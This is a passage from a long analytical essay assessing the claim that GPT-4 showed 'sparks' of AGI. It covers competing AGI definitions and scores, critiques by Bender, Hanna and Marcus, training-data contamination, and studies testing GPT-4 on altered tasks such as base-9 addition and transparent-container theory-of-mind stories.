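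The reply is weaker when researchers claim that a system is close to "human level", because they then have to decide which humans they mean. Bubeck's team compared GPT-4's programming with that of an average software engineer, which does rank people, but by a particular skill and not by inborn general worth. Bender and Hanna's argument is a good reason to distrust any single score for intelligence, and to be careful with a phrase that people have used to do so much harm. It doesn't show that the idea of a machine with a very wide range of abilities is incoherent.

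Some in the ethics camp also raised an objection that doesn't depend on the history of IQ. Gebru and Émile Torres in 2024, and Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues in 2025, argued that AGI is too unscoped to engineer or test. Engineers normally start by specifying what a system is for, where people will use it and what counts as failure, and they can then test it against that specification. A system that is supposed to do anything has no list of intended uses, so it's hard to see what would count as testing it properly.

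The lack of a specification is a serious problem for a company that wants to build and sell AGI. It is less of a problem for the Sparks paper, since GPT-4 already existed and the team could try it on whatever tasks they liked. But it makes the word "incomplete" hard to interpret, because nobody can say how much is missing.

### What the claim asserts without its definition

After removing the citation, the Sparks team still described AGI as a system that can reason, plan and learn from experience at or above human level, so Bender exaggerated when saying in 2025 that the removal had left the team "with nothing". According to the book excerpt, the paper does contain a preliminary definition, though one with no references to psychology.

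Losing the 1994 definition mattered little, because it had never been much use for judging GPT-4. Gottfredson had given an open-ended list of abilities ("among other things") and had not said how much of each a person needs, or whether someone who completely lacks one still counts as intelligent. She had no reason to, since she was writing about people, who nearly all have some of each. GPT-4 had some of these abilities to a high degree but could hardly learn from experience, and her definition gives no way to decide whether such a system is intelligent.

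Without it, the paper makes the factual claim that GPT-4 could do a wide variety of tasks that require intelligence in people, often about as well as a competent person, but was poor at planning and kept no memory between sessions. It also proposes "early AGI" as a reasonable name for such a system.

Aguilera Briones overstates the agreement when he writes that people largely agreed about what the model did and argued only over whether it counted as general intelligence. Critics also doubted that the team's tests measured what the team took them to measure (their construct validity). But he is right about the label, because further tests of GPT-4 could not have settled what to call it. A claim with such a loosely defined key term is also very hard to refute.

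### Three standards for GPT-4

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. By this definition, a system that has had enormous amounts of practice may be very skilled without being very intelligent. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests therefore use puzzles that people find easy but can't have practised. In 2025, according to Aguilera Briones, the best entry in the annual ARC-AGI competition still solved only 24% of the hidden set of puzzles.

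GPT-4's bar exam result is very weak evidence of intelligence under Chollet's definition unless we know how much law the model had read, which OpenAI did not say. The best evidence in the Sparks paper would be GPT-4's use of commands that Bubeck invented, because it started using them after a single explanation in English. But it kept nothing it had learned after the session ended. Chollet's definition gives no grounds for calling GPT-4 an early AGI, though it suggests which of the team's experiments were worth pursuing.

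Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind came much closer to agreeing with Bubeck. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), they graded systems on performance, from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". They also classed each system as narrow or general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a narrow system at the "Virtuoso" level. An "emerging AGI" equals or slightly beats an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Scientific American reported that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were at this level. GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT in the Microsoft team's comparisons, so it must belong there too.

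Much of this apparently independent support for "early AGI" comes from the choice of names. Any scale of AGI that puts the chatbots of the day at its lowest level makes them a kind of AGI by definition. *How Far Are We From AGI?* (2024) likewise places the best systems of its time at its lowest level, which it calls "Embryonic AGI". Aguilera Briones points out that the DeepMind level matching what most people had meant by AGI is "Competent", and that no public system had reached it.

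The step from "Emerging" to "Competent" is also bigger than it seems, because the comparison group changes. In the DeepMind table, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the emerging level is compared with an unskilled human, while the higher levels are percentiles of *skilled* adults, such as the 90th for "Expert" and the 99th for "Virtuoso". Morris called the scheme "a very practical, empirical definition", but she and her colleagues did not say which tasks to use, how many a system must manage to count as general, or how to measure human performance. The framework was nonetheless gaining popularity by late 2024, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024).

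OpenAI's charter has a more demanding definition than any of these. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which GPT-4 did not do. Journalists have also reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, whose researchers wrote the "Sparks" paper, considered defining AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. GPT-4 was nowhere near meeting that definition either.

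### A score of 27%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) made the most detailed attempt to put a number on GPT-4's generality. It defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. Critics had quoted Marcus's remark about ladders and the moon against the Sparks paper.

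Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and smell. They gave each of the ten remaining domains 10 points, so a score of 100% means AGI.

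| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Some of GPT-4's zeros are unsurprising, since Microsoft's version could not see or hear, and a unicorn in drawing code doesn't count as generating an image. But with sight and hearing excluded, GPT-4 still scores only 27 points out of 80, or about 34%. The zero for storing memories matches Bubeck's main reservation. Bubeck had wanted only memory and learning before calling GPT-4 a full AGI, yet full marks for memory storage would have raised its score on this scale only from 27% to 37%.

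The zero for on-the-spot reasoning is much harder to reconcile with the Sparks paper. GPT-4 scored nothing for deduction, induction, planning, theory of mind or adapting to unstated rules, yet Bubeck's team had rated GPT-4's theory of mind as very advanced. In one sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the cashier, and the question is whether she is likely to know about the mould. This isn't obviously harder than Peter Lee's puzzle about the cat.

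This is probably partly because a model gets credit only if it passes a threshold. For American history, it needs the top mark in the exam that US high-school students take for college credit, and it must also pass checks for memorisation. A model that often answers correctly but slips when a question is reworded could score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues were testing what GPT-4 could do reliably, whereas Bubeck's team was interested in its best performance. Even so, "negligible" is a strong word for the reasoning of a model that could follow the story about John, Mark and the cat.

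The total also depends on how one adds up the points. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an ordinary average lets a model make up for having no long-term memory by knowing a lot of history. He used a family of averages instead. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages, then

average(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and the lower *p* is, the more a weak domain pulls down the result. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. He then averaged the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58%, in the version he used, to 24%.

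Another choice of weights would change the total again. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but gives half the marks to sensorimotor skills, so a model without a body could never score more than 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their equal weights are one option among many and that the total can mislead, and they recommend also reporting the score for each domain. Their abstract gives the totals, and people mostly remember those.

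### Bender and Hanna's reply

Hanna and Bender (2025) discussed the paper on their podcast on 8 December, where Bender said, "Scratch an AGI definition, find a eugenicist." Hanna looked up the psychologists behind CHC theory and found that Raymond Cattell's Wikipedia entry had a section on his views on race and eugenics, and that John Carroll had signed Gottfredson's statement. Cattell had signed it too, but John Horn, the theory's other namesake, had not; the Horn on the list is Joseph Horn. Arthur Jensen, whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite when they compare overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine, also signed the statement.

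The criticism about ranking applies more to this paper than to the Sparks paper. Hanna argued that dividing ability into ten kinds makes no difference if you then add them up into one number. Bender added that CHC theory is a way to rank people, not a model of how they think. She has a point, because factor analysis can only detect abilities in which people differ. If everyone could do something equally well, the scores would not vary and no factor would appear. The theory could therefore miss things that every adult can do and a machine can't, which are the things one would want to test.

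People don't always use CHC theory in the way its history would suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues took the theory from the tradition that Bender and Hanna condemn, and used it to judge GPT-4 much less favorably than Microsoft's researchers had.

The pair also objected to particular tests. One working-memory task is to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse it, and Bender joked that her Python script must be "1% AGI". Passing such a test is no sign of intelligence by itself, but Hendrycks and colleagues want one system that passes all of them, which her script would not. Bender also complained that the history questions were divided into European, US, world and art history, which she attributed to how the American exams are organised. Hanna called the result "white history". Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral.

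Bender also asked why speed should matter at all. She asked whether a machine made of rocks and tides would count as an AGI if it could do everything one wanted from an AGI, but over geological time. She thought speed was on the list only because people associate quick answers with cleverness, and Hanna called this ableist. The objection to the definition is fair, but it hardly affects the verdict on GPT-4. Without the speed domain, GPT-4 would still score 27%, and GPT-5 would rise to 60%.

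Bender suspected that Hendrycks and colleagues had heard the complaint that AGI was unscoped and had tried to hide the problem. Their long list of tasks makes AGI measurable, but it leaves out what anyone would use the system for, which an engineer would need to know. Seven months before the definition came out, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had written in *Superintelligence Strategy* that "AGI" was "not very useful" and that there would be no clear finish line. They proposed watching for three dangerous abilities instead: carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks, doing expert-level virology and conducting AI research without human help.

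## Whether the tests showed reasoning or recall

Scoring GPT-4 on ten domains and monitoring its successors for dangerous skills both depend on good tests. Bubeck's team concluded from its tests that GPT-4 used a general ability to solve new and difficult problems. In 2023, several groups of researchers investigated how much of its success could have come from text in its training data.

### Exams made for people

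Bender thought the tests had a more basic flaw. In her podcast episode with Hanna on the Sparks paper, she called the paper failed science because it lacked construct validity, meaning that its tests might not measure intelligence at all. Her example was the bar exam, which is supposed to check whether a person has the knowledge a lawyer needs, though how well it does this is debatable. Nobody had shown that a language model's score on the exam corresponds to anything of interest.

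The same score can mean different things for a person and a model because an examiner sees only a few answers and must guess what else the candidate can do. That guess relies on facts about people. One example, from Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, is that human candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, wrote that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than like a lawyer's work. A model that has read many such questions can therefore get by with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. They also thought the exam gave too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at.

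This is a serious objection to OpenAI's launch announcement, which relied heavily on exam scores. It is less damaging to the Sparks paper, which had warned that exams for people could mislead. The team invented problems, arguing that GPT-4 could not have memorised answers to questions that nobody had asked before. Bender said she had only skimmed the paper and wasn't going to spend time on the long stretches of GPT-4 output, where most of these problems appear. The invented problems also need some argument for their validity, since it isn't obvious what drawing a unicorn measures.

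### Questions GPT-4 had already seen

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. A good score on such a test may reflect recall rather than reasoning.

OpenAI checked whether the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. The company removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and discarded the question if any of them turned up in the training text. Narayanan and Kapoor called this superficial, because a copy of the question with different names and numbers could go undetected. The check flagged 39% of the questions in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPT-4 scored 163 on the whole exam and 167 on the remaining questions. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, an article in the newsletter The Kaitchup, argues that the score may have risen because the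 discarded questions were the hardest ones. No human had taken the remaining 61% as a separate exam, so there were no human scores to compare with the 167.

Recall is easier to detect with programming contests because every problem has a date. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that runs such contests, and it solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access. They concluded that GPT-4 had at least partly memorised the solutions.

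Twenty problems is a small sample, but a drop from ten to zero is hard to explain by chance. It shows both contamination and that GPT-4 was bad at contest problems it hadn't seen, even easy ones.

Bubeck's team had anticipated this difficulty. One of their coding tests used 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022, well after GPT-4's training ended, and the model did about as well as the site's human users. That result is hard to reconcile with its score of zero out of ten on Codeforces. LeetCode collects exercises from job interviews, and an old interview question can be newly posted there, so a recent date doesn't guarantee a new problem. Codeforces problems, which are written for contests, probably also require more ingenuity.

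Most exams can't be sorted by date, so nobody outside OpenAI could repeat this check on them. The bar exam seems to have avoided contamination, because legal specialists helping OpenAI apparently gave GPT-4 a new one. Contamination is therefore a weak explanation for GPT-4's most famous exam result, and Bender's objection is the one that matters for that result.

Even if a particular sum was not in GPT-4's training data, the model might have learned a method that works only for sums of the usual kind, which a search for copies would not reveal. To test for this, researchers changed a detail in familiar tasks.

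### The bag of popcorn

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass theory-of-mind tests made for children. One test was a story about John, Mark and a cat that moves from a basket to a box, the same plot that Peter Lee tried on GPT-4. Psychologists have used stories like it since the 1980s. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, says that GPT-4's training data probably included such tests.

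*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories that should have changed the answers. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave chocolate 95%. In other versions, it gave chocolate 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she had believed it, and 87% even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

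The results also depended on details unrelated to the story. Ullman corrected an early version of the paper because an accidental double space had caused one of the wrong answers. With a single space, GPT-3.5 got that question right.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine might correctly answer a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and then fail completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to say it has learned to multiply with 99% success, because the failure suggests it has only memorised a table.

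This is a good argument, but Ullman tested GPT-3.5, not GPT-4, on eight variations of two stories. GPT-4 could handle at least one of the variations. When Ullman asked where Mark, who moved the cat, thinks it is, GPT-3.5 wrongly gave the basket a 99% probability. GPT-4 had answered correctly when Lee asked the same question.

GPT-4 did do badly on stories with transparent containers. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, gave it 14 such stories, 20 times each. It chose the right one of two possible answers only 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Kosinski had reported 90% for the original stories. Pi and colleagues then added a few words at a time to find out where GPT-4 went wrong. Saying that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. When the character read the label and "then" looked at the container,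 accuracy rose to 40%. When she also recognised what was inside, it rose to 90%.

They checked whether any extra sentence of this sort would help. GPT-4 got only 27% right when told that the character recognised what the label said, and 56% when told that she *visualised* what was inside. So it apparently failed to infer that someone who looks at a see-through container knows what is in it, though it could usually work out the rest once told this.

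The result weakens the argument that failing a variant shows the model solved the original by recall. A model that only matched stories to a stock plot should not have improved, because the longer story is no closer to that plot than the shorter one. But the added words also nearly give away the answer. Pi and colleagues concede that knowing what other people can see is a crucial part of theory of mind, so they credit GPT-4 with more than pattern matching but less than a robust human ability.

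*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found that both people and language models did almost perfectly on the ordinary false-belief stories. But according to Pi and colleagues, the study's human participants were also relatively unsuccessful when the containers were transparent. Ullman's assumption that such changes wouldn't matter to anyone who has a theory of mind therefore seems wrong, at least for this one.

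### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues used the same idea much more systematically. They changed a rule in each of eleven tasks so that the same reasoning would still work but a remembered answer would not. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9.

In ordinary base 10, the left-hand digit of a two-digit number counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines. The only digits are 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is 10. To add 46 and 37 in base 9:

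1. Add the right-hand digits. 6 + 7 is thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so write 4 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the 1. 4 + 3 + 1 is eight, so write 8.

In base 9, 46 + 37 = 84. Converted to base 10, 46 is 4 × 9 + 6 = 42 and 37 is 3 × 9 + 7 = 34, which add up to 76, or 8 × 9 + 4. Someone who understands carrying only has to carry at 9 instead of 10, whereas someone who has memorised sums will write 83, the base-10 answer.

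Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a thousand sums in each base and told it to think step by step. It got 98% right in base 10 and 39% in base 9. To check that it understood the instruction, they also asked it for the number after a given one, and it was right 90% of the time in base 9. Misunderstanding therefore explains only a small part of the drop. The table gives the results for this task and four of the others, all with step-by-step prompting.

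| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | GPT-4, usual | GPT-4, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% |
| Working out what a program returns | Positions in a list start at 0 | Positions start at 1 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Giving the coordinates of three objects | Normal compass directions | Compass turned by 180° | 98% | 9% |
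| Drawing an object in code | Upright | Upside down | 86% | 51% |

In the last task, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw a hundred objects, including a unicorn, as Bubeck's team had, but did not let it use commands that rotate a finished picture. It could draw the unicorn upright but struggled to produce anything meaningful upside down or on its side. Bubeck's team had also tested a turned unicorn, but they supplied the drawing and asked GPT-4 only to add the horn. GPT-4 could evidently find the head in an altered drawing but could not plan an altered drawing from scratch.

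GPT-4's accuracy depended more on how often a rule appears in ordinary text than on how close it is to the usual rule. When GPT-4 answered without writing out steps, it got 82% of the sums right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use. In bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarely used, it got 23% and 38%. One would expect these results if GPT-4's skill at addition came partly from the many examples in its training data.

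Recall can't fully explain the results, though. GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, and it tended to do well on the changed versions of tasks it was good at in their usual form. When the researchers put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained, since it scored almost 100% in base 10. But a memorised table of sums can hardly explain how 16 examples more than doubled its score, and learning within a session was one of the abilities that Bubeck's team had credited to it. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum.

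They also suspect that people might do worse under the changed rules if hurried, but not if given time to think and revise. This is plausible for base 9, but they didn't test any people. Some of the changed tasks are also a little harder in themselves. One was to name a given note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often do this by finding the note in the familiar key and then shifting it, which takes two steps instead of one.

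### Ciphers and long multiplication

The title of *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is a reply to the Sparks paper. Autoregression means next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues argued that, whatever sparks of general intelligence GPT-4 might show, it would also bear traces of having been built to predict the next word. They compared this to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs.

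"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that GPT-4 would do better when a task is common, when the right answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is a likely piece of text. None of this should matter if the task has fixed rules. One of the paper's eleven tasks was decoding a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12, but the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

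GPT-4 was also much more accurate when the correct answer was a probable piece of text. It decoded one simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a natural sentence, and 13% of the time when the message was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. In an example with numbers, it could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

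McCoy and colleagues looked for tasks that would be difficult for GPT-4, so 13% isn't a typical success rate. The difference between the paired tasks is still good evidence, because both versions follow the same rule. It also suggests a problem with the Microsoft team's approach. The team chose requests with unusual subjects, such as Gandhi writing about an electron, but most of the answers were fluent English or ordinary code, where McCoy and colleagues would expect GPT-4 to perform best.

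Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied multi-step tasks, including multiplication, in *Faith and Fate*. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. Bubeck's team had already reported that GPT-4 often made mistakes in routine calculation, but Dziri and colleagues wanted to know whether it was following a method at all. They couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, so they trained the older GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even when it wrote out the steps.

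Two further findings point to recall. Test problems that the model got right were more likely than those it got wrong to contain chunks of calculation that had appeared in its training. When it multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it hadn't been trained on, 82% of its *correct* answers had a mistake in the working. Such mistakes should normally lead to a wrong answer, so the model probably reached many of these answers some other way.

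Dziri and colleagues also argued that long calculations must go wrong in the end. Suppose that a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and that once it has gone wrong it gets back to the right value with probability at most *c*. If *s*ₙ is its chance of being right after *n* steps, then

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε) × *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c* × (1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

The first term is the chance that a right value stays right, and the second is the chance that a wrong one recovers. As the number of steps grows, the upper bound on *s*ₙ approaches *c* / (*c* + ε). If a model has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step and a 0.1% chance of recovering from one, its chance of answering a very long problem correctly is at most about 5%.

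The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends on *c* being tiny, which is a reasonable assumption only if models recover from mistakes by luck. If a model checked its work and had a 20% chance of repairing a mistake at each step, the limit would be 91%. GPT-4 was poor at checking its work, so the argument applies to it fairly well. Other systems may do better, and Dziri and colleagues recommended adding ways to plan and revise.

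### What later models fixed

These results all come from models from 2023 or earlier, and some of the weaknesses have since gone. The main change was reasoning models, which companies train to write out their working at length before they answer, often by rewarding them for solutions that a computer can check.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's changes, because newer models might have read the old ones. Reasoning models coped with the changes more consistently than other models. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right solution but have not acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds. They may be right, but unreliability was the main complaint against the earlier models.

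The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* include a similar test, with an object hidden in one of several coloured containers. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the container where the character would wrongly expect to find the object. GPT-4o, released a year after GPT-4, was erratic. It gave that container only 43% in one condition, and in another it sometimes answered as if the character would remember where the container had stood rather than which container it was.

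Models have also learned to solve programming problems that are too new to be in their training data. The LiveCodeBench Pro test collects problems as each contest starts, before anyone can post a solution. According to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*, OpenAI's o4-mini reached a rating of 1,793 with one attempt per problem and 2,334 with ten. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored nearly 1,400 points higher in combinatorics than its predecessor, V3. But reasoning helped very little with problems that depend on spotting a key observation, which seem similar to the discontinuous tasks that Bubeck's team described.

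Mitchell acknowledges in The Yale Review that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. Nobody can do these things by looking up the answers. But she thinks the systems still fail in odd ways. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count.

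A particular failure like this may not last long because models change quickly, but the general complaint has persisted, including among people who build the systems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Uneven ability

Researchers now often call this pattern "jagged intelligence". A system may do extremely well at one task and fail at another that seems almost the same to people. Mitchell points out that in people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. Psychologists derived *g* from this regularity, and it also makes exams useful, because an examiner can ask a few questions and trust that the candidate's other abilities are at roughly the same level. With a language model, the examiner may happen to ask only about what it does best.

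McCoy and colleagues note that tests designed for people show what a model has in common with people but miss weaknesses that people don't have. For example, a person who can decode a cipher with a shift of 13 can also decode one with a shift of 12, so a test for people has no reason to include both.

Mitchell wants AI researchers to learn from psychologists who study babies and animals and spend years learning to design controls that rule out other explanations for a success. She describes a network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because photographs of the malignant ones often included a ruler. Bubeck's team had compared their findings and changed their questions with a similar aim, but they used few controls. The closest was probably a test in which they removed the horn from GPT-4's code for drawing a unicorn and asked it to put the horn back.

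The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that people draw the wrong conclusion from odd failures. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they don't believe minds can be ranked on a single scale. Human intelligence is merely the kind familiar to us. AI systems have a very different structure and history, so we should expect them to be strange, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

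In their view, a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a creature that sees differently, but nobody takes this as proof that people are stupid. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is very little evidence of what a machine can do elsewhere, even if it is some evidence of what a person can do.

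I think this is compatible with Ullman's view that a single failure should outweigh many successes, although the two seem contradictory until one asks which claim the failure is meant to refute.

One clear failure at multiplication is strong evidence that a machine has not learned to multiply, because the method works for all numbers. But one failure is weak evidence against the claim that a machine can do a wide range of tasks, so a critic needs a pattern of failures across many tasks. Wu and colleagues and McCoy and colleagues found such a pattern in GPT-4. They also found that it kept some of its ability nearly everywhere they tested it, which a system that only recited could not have done.

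Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view creates a different difficulty for Bubeck's team. Calling GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI suggests that AI progresses from narrow systems to general ones and that GPT-4 was partway there. Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to abandon the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. If they are right, later systems could far surpass people at mathematics or programming and still have gaps in the same places as GPT-4, and the complete AGI that GPT-4 was supposed to be an early version of might never exist.

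## The charge that the claim was unfalsifiable and promotional

If a complete AGI may never exist, it is hard to disprove the claim that GPT-4 was an early version of one. Gary Marcus raised a similar difficulty in *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?*, an essay he posted within days of the preprint. He called the paper a press release "masquerading as science".

Critics who made this charge usually complained that the claim was too vague to refute, that nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could check it, and that it was advertising. These complaints are worth assessing separately, because a claim can be sincere even if it is vague, and true even if it is also advertising.

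### Could a calculator be an early AGI?

Marcus thought the claim was silly because it was "entirely open to interpretation". He asked whether the description of an early, incomplete AGI might also fit a calculator, Siri, or Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions. A calculator could fit because it does something that takes intelligence in people and is clearly incomplete.

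A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The worry about "early" and "incomplete" is that they leave room for any failure. For example, in *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), Wired asked ChatGPT for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. Only three were real words that fitted ("inkjet", "anklet" and "hikers"), and when Wired asked which ones were wrong, ChatGPT included "inkjet" and "hikers". GPT-4 sometimes got the whole list right, but then it often apologised anyway and answered the follow-up question wrongly. Wired asked whether such a system could really be smarter than people. Bubeck's team could have answered that they had said it was incomplete, and they could have given the same answer however many more failures were found.

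Still, the calculator is a poor counterexample. The team justified the label by the "breadth and depth" of what GPT-4 could do, and a calculator has no breadth. Siri has a little more, but it mostly hands requests to functions that engineers built one at a time. Models closer to GPT-4 are harder to exclude. The team put ChatGPT in the same new group of more general models, which raises the question of whether it was an early AGI too. The same question applies to GPT-3, which could already translate, summarise and write simple programs in 2020. The paper sets no minimum for breadth, so no test result could have shown that GPT-4 fell short.

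The wording also makes the claim harder to refute. The team wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed" as an early AGI, so a critic would have to show that no reasonable person could see it that way, which is much harder than showing that GPT-4 is not an early AGI.

The modest claim, that GPT-4 was more general than earlier AI, was falsifiable. It would have been false if an older system had matched GPT-4 across law, medicine and programming, or if GPT-4 had dropped to guesswork whenever a question differed from its training text. Wu and colleagues tested for such a drop by changing the rules of familiar tasks. GPT-4 lost a lot of accuracy but still beat chance on most of them, so the claim survived this test.

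Parts of the bold claim were also falsifiable. The team said that GPT-4 solved new and difficult tasks at close to human level. GPT-4 solved none of ten recent Codeforces problems, which counts against that claim for contest programming, and similar results in enough other fields would have refuted it. Calling GPT-4 an "early version" of AGI also implies a forecast that developers could reach full AGI by adding what it lacked. That forecast would turn out wrong if GPT-4's successors stopped improving, or if developers had to abandon the approach and start again. Nobody could have observed either outcome in March 2023, but a claim can be falsifiable long before anyone can test it.

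No test could have settled whether GPT-4's abilities deserved the name "sparks" of general intelligence, especially after the team withdrew the definition it had borrowed. Marcus is right about that, but he is wrong if he means that nothing could refute the rest of the paper.

He didn't quite treat the claim as irrefutable himself. In the same essay he argued that GPT-4 had little to do with AGI, because it still made things up, was still unreliable and still couldn't plan complex tasks. Those are observations, and he offered them as evidence against the claim. (A reader replied underneath that nobody had ever defined AGI as a system that makes no mistakes, since people make plenty.)

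The term AGI was already vague before Microsoft's team used it. Wired pointed out that Altman had described AGI as anything "generally smarter than humans". Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere for AI, told the magazine that many questions about AGI had more to do with values than with technology, and that a single event was unlikely to mark its arrival. The team can't be blamed for lacking an agreed definition, but they could still have said what result would change their minds. They came closest when they wrote that the only real test might be whether a system could produce new knowledge, such as a theorem. They called GPT-4 an early AGI even though they said it couldn't do this.

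### What outsiders could check

The secrecy troubled Marcus more. He compared the two companies to a crank who wants scientific credit for a great idea but will show only its output, not how it works. Coca-Cola can keep its formula secret, he wrote, but it doesn't get scientific credit for it. Since outsiders had no access to GPT-4's training data, he concluded that nobody could seriously test whether it had general intelligence, and he called such claims "unreviewed and unreviewable". In another essay, he added that nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures without knowing what had gone into it.

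He was right that the training data would have settled a lot. With it, the team could have searched for TikZ unicorns instead of guessing that nobody had drawn one. But "unreviewable" was too strong, because researchers found ways to test GPT-4 without the data. Narayanan and Kapoor sorted programming problems by date, and Wu and colleagues invented rules that would rarely have appeared in its training data. They worked with the public model and learned things about it that Microsoft's team had not reported.

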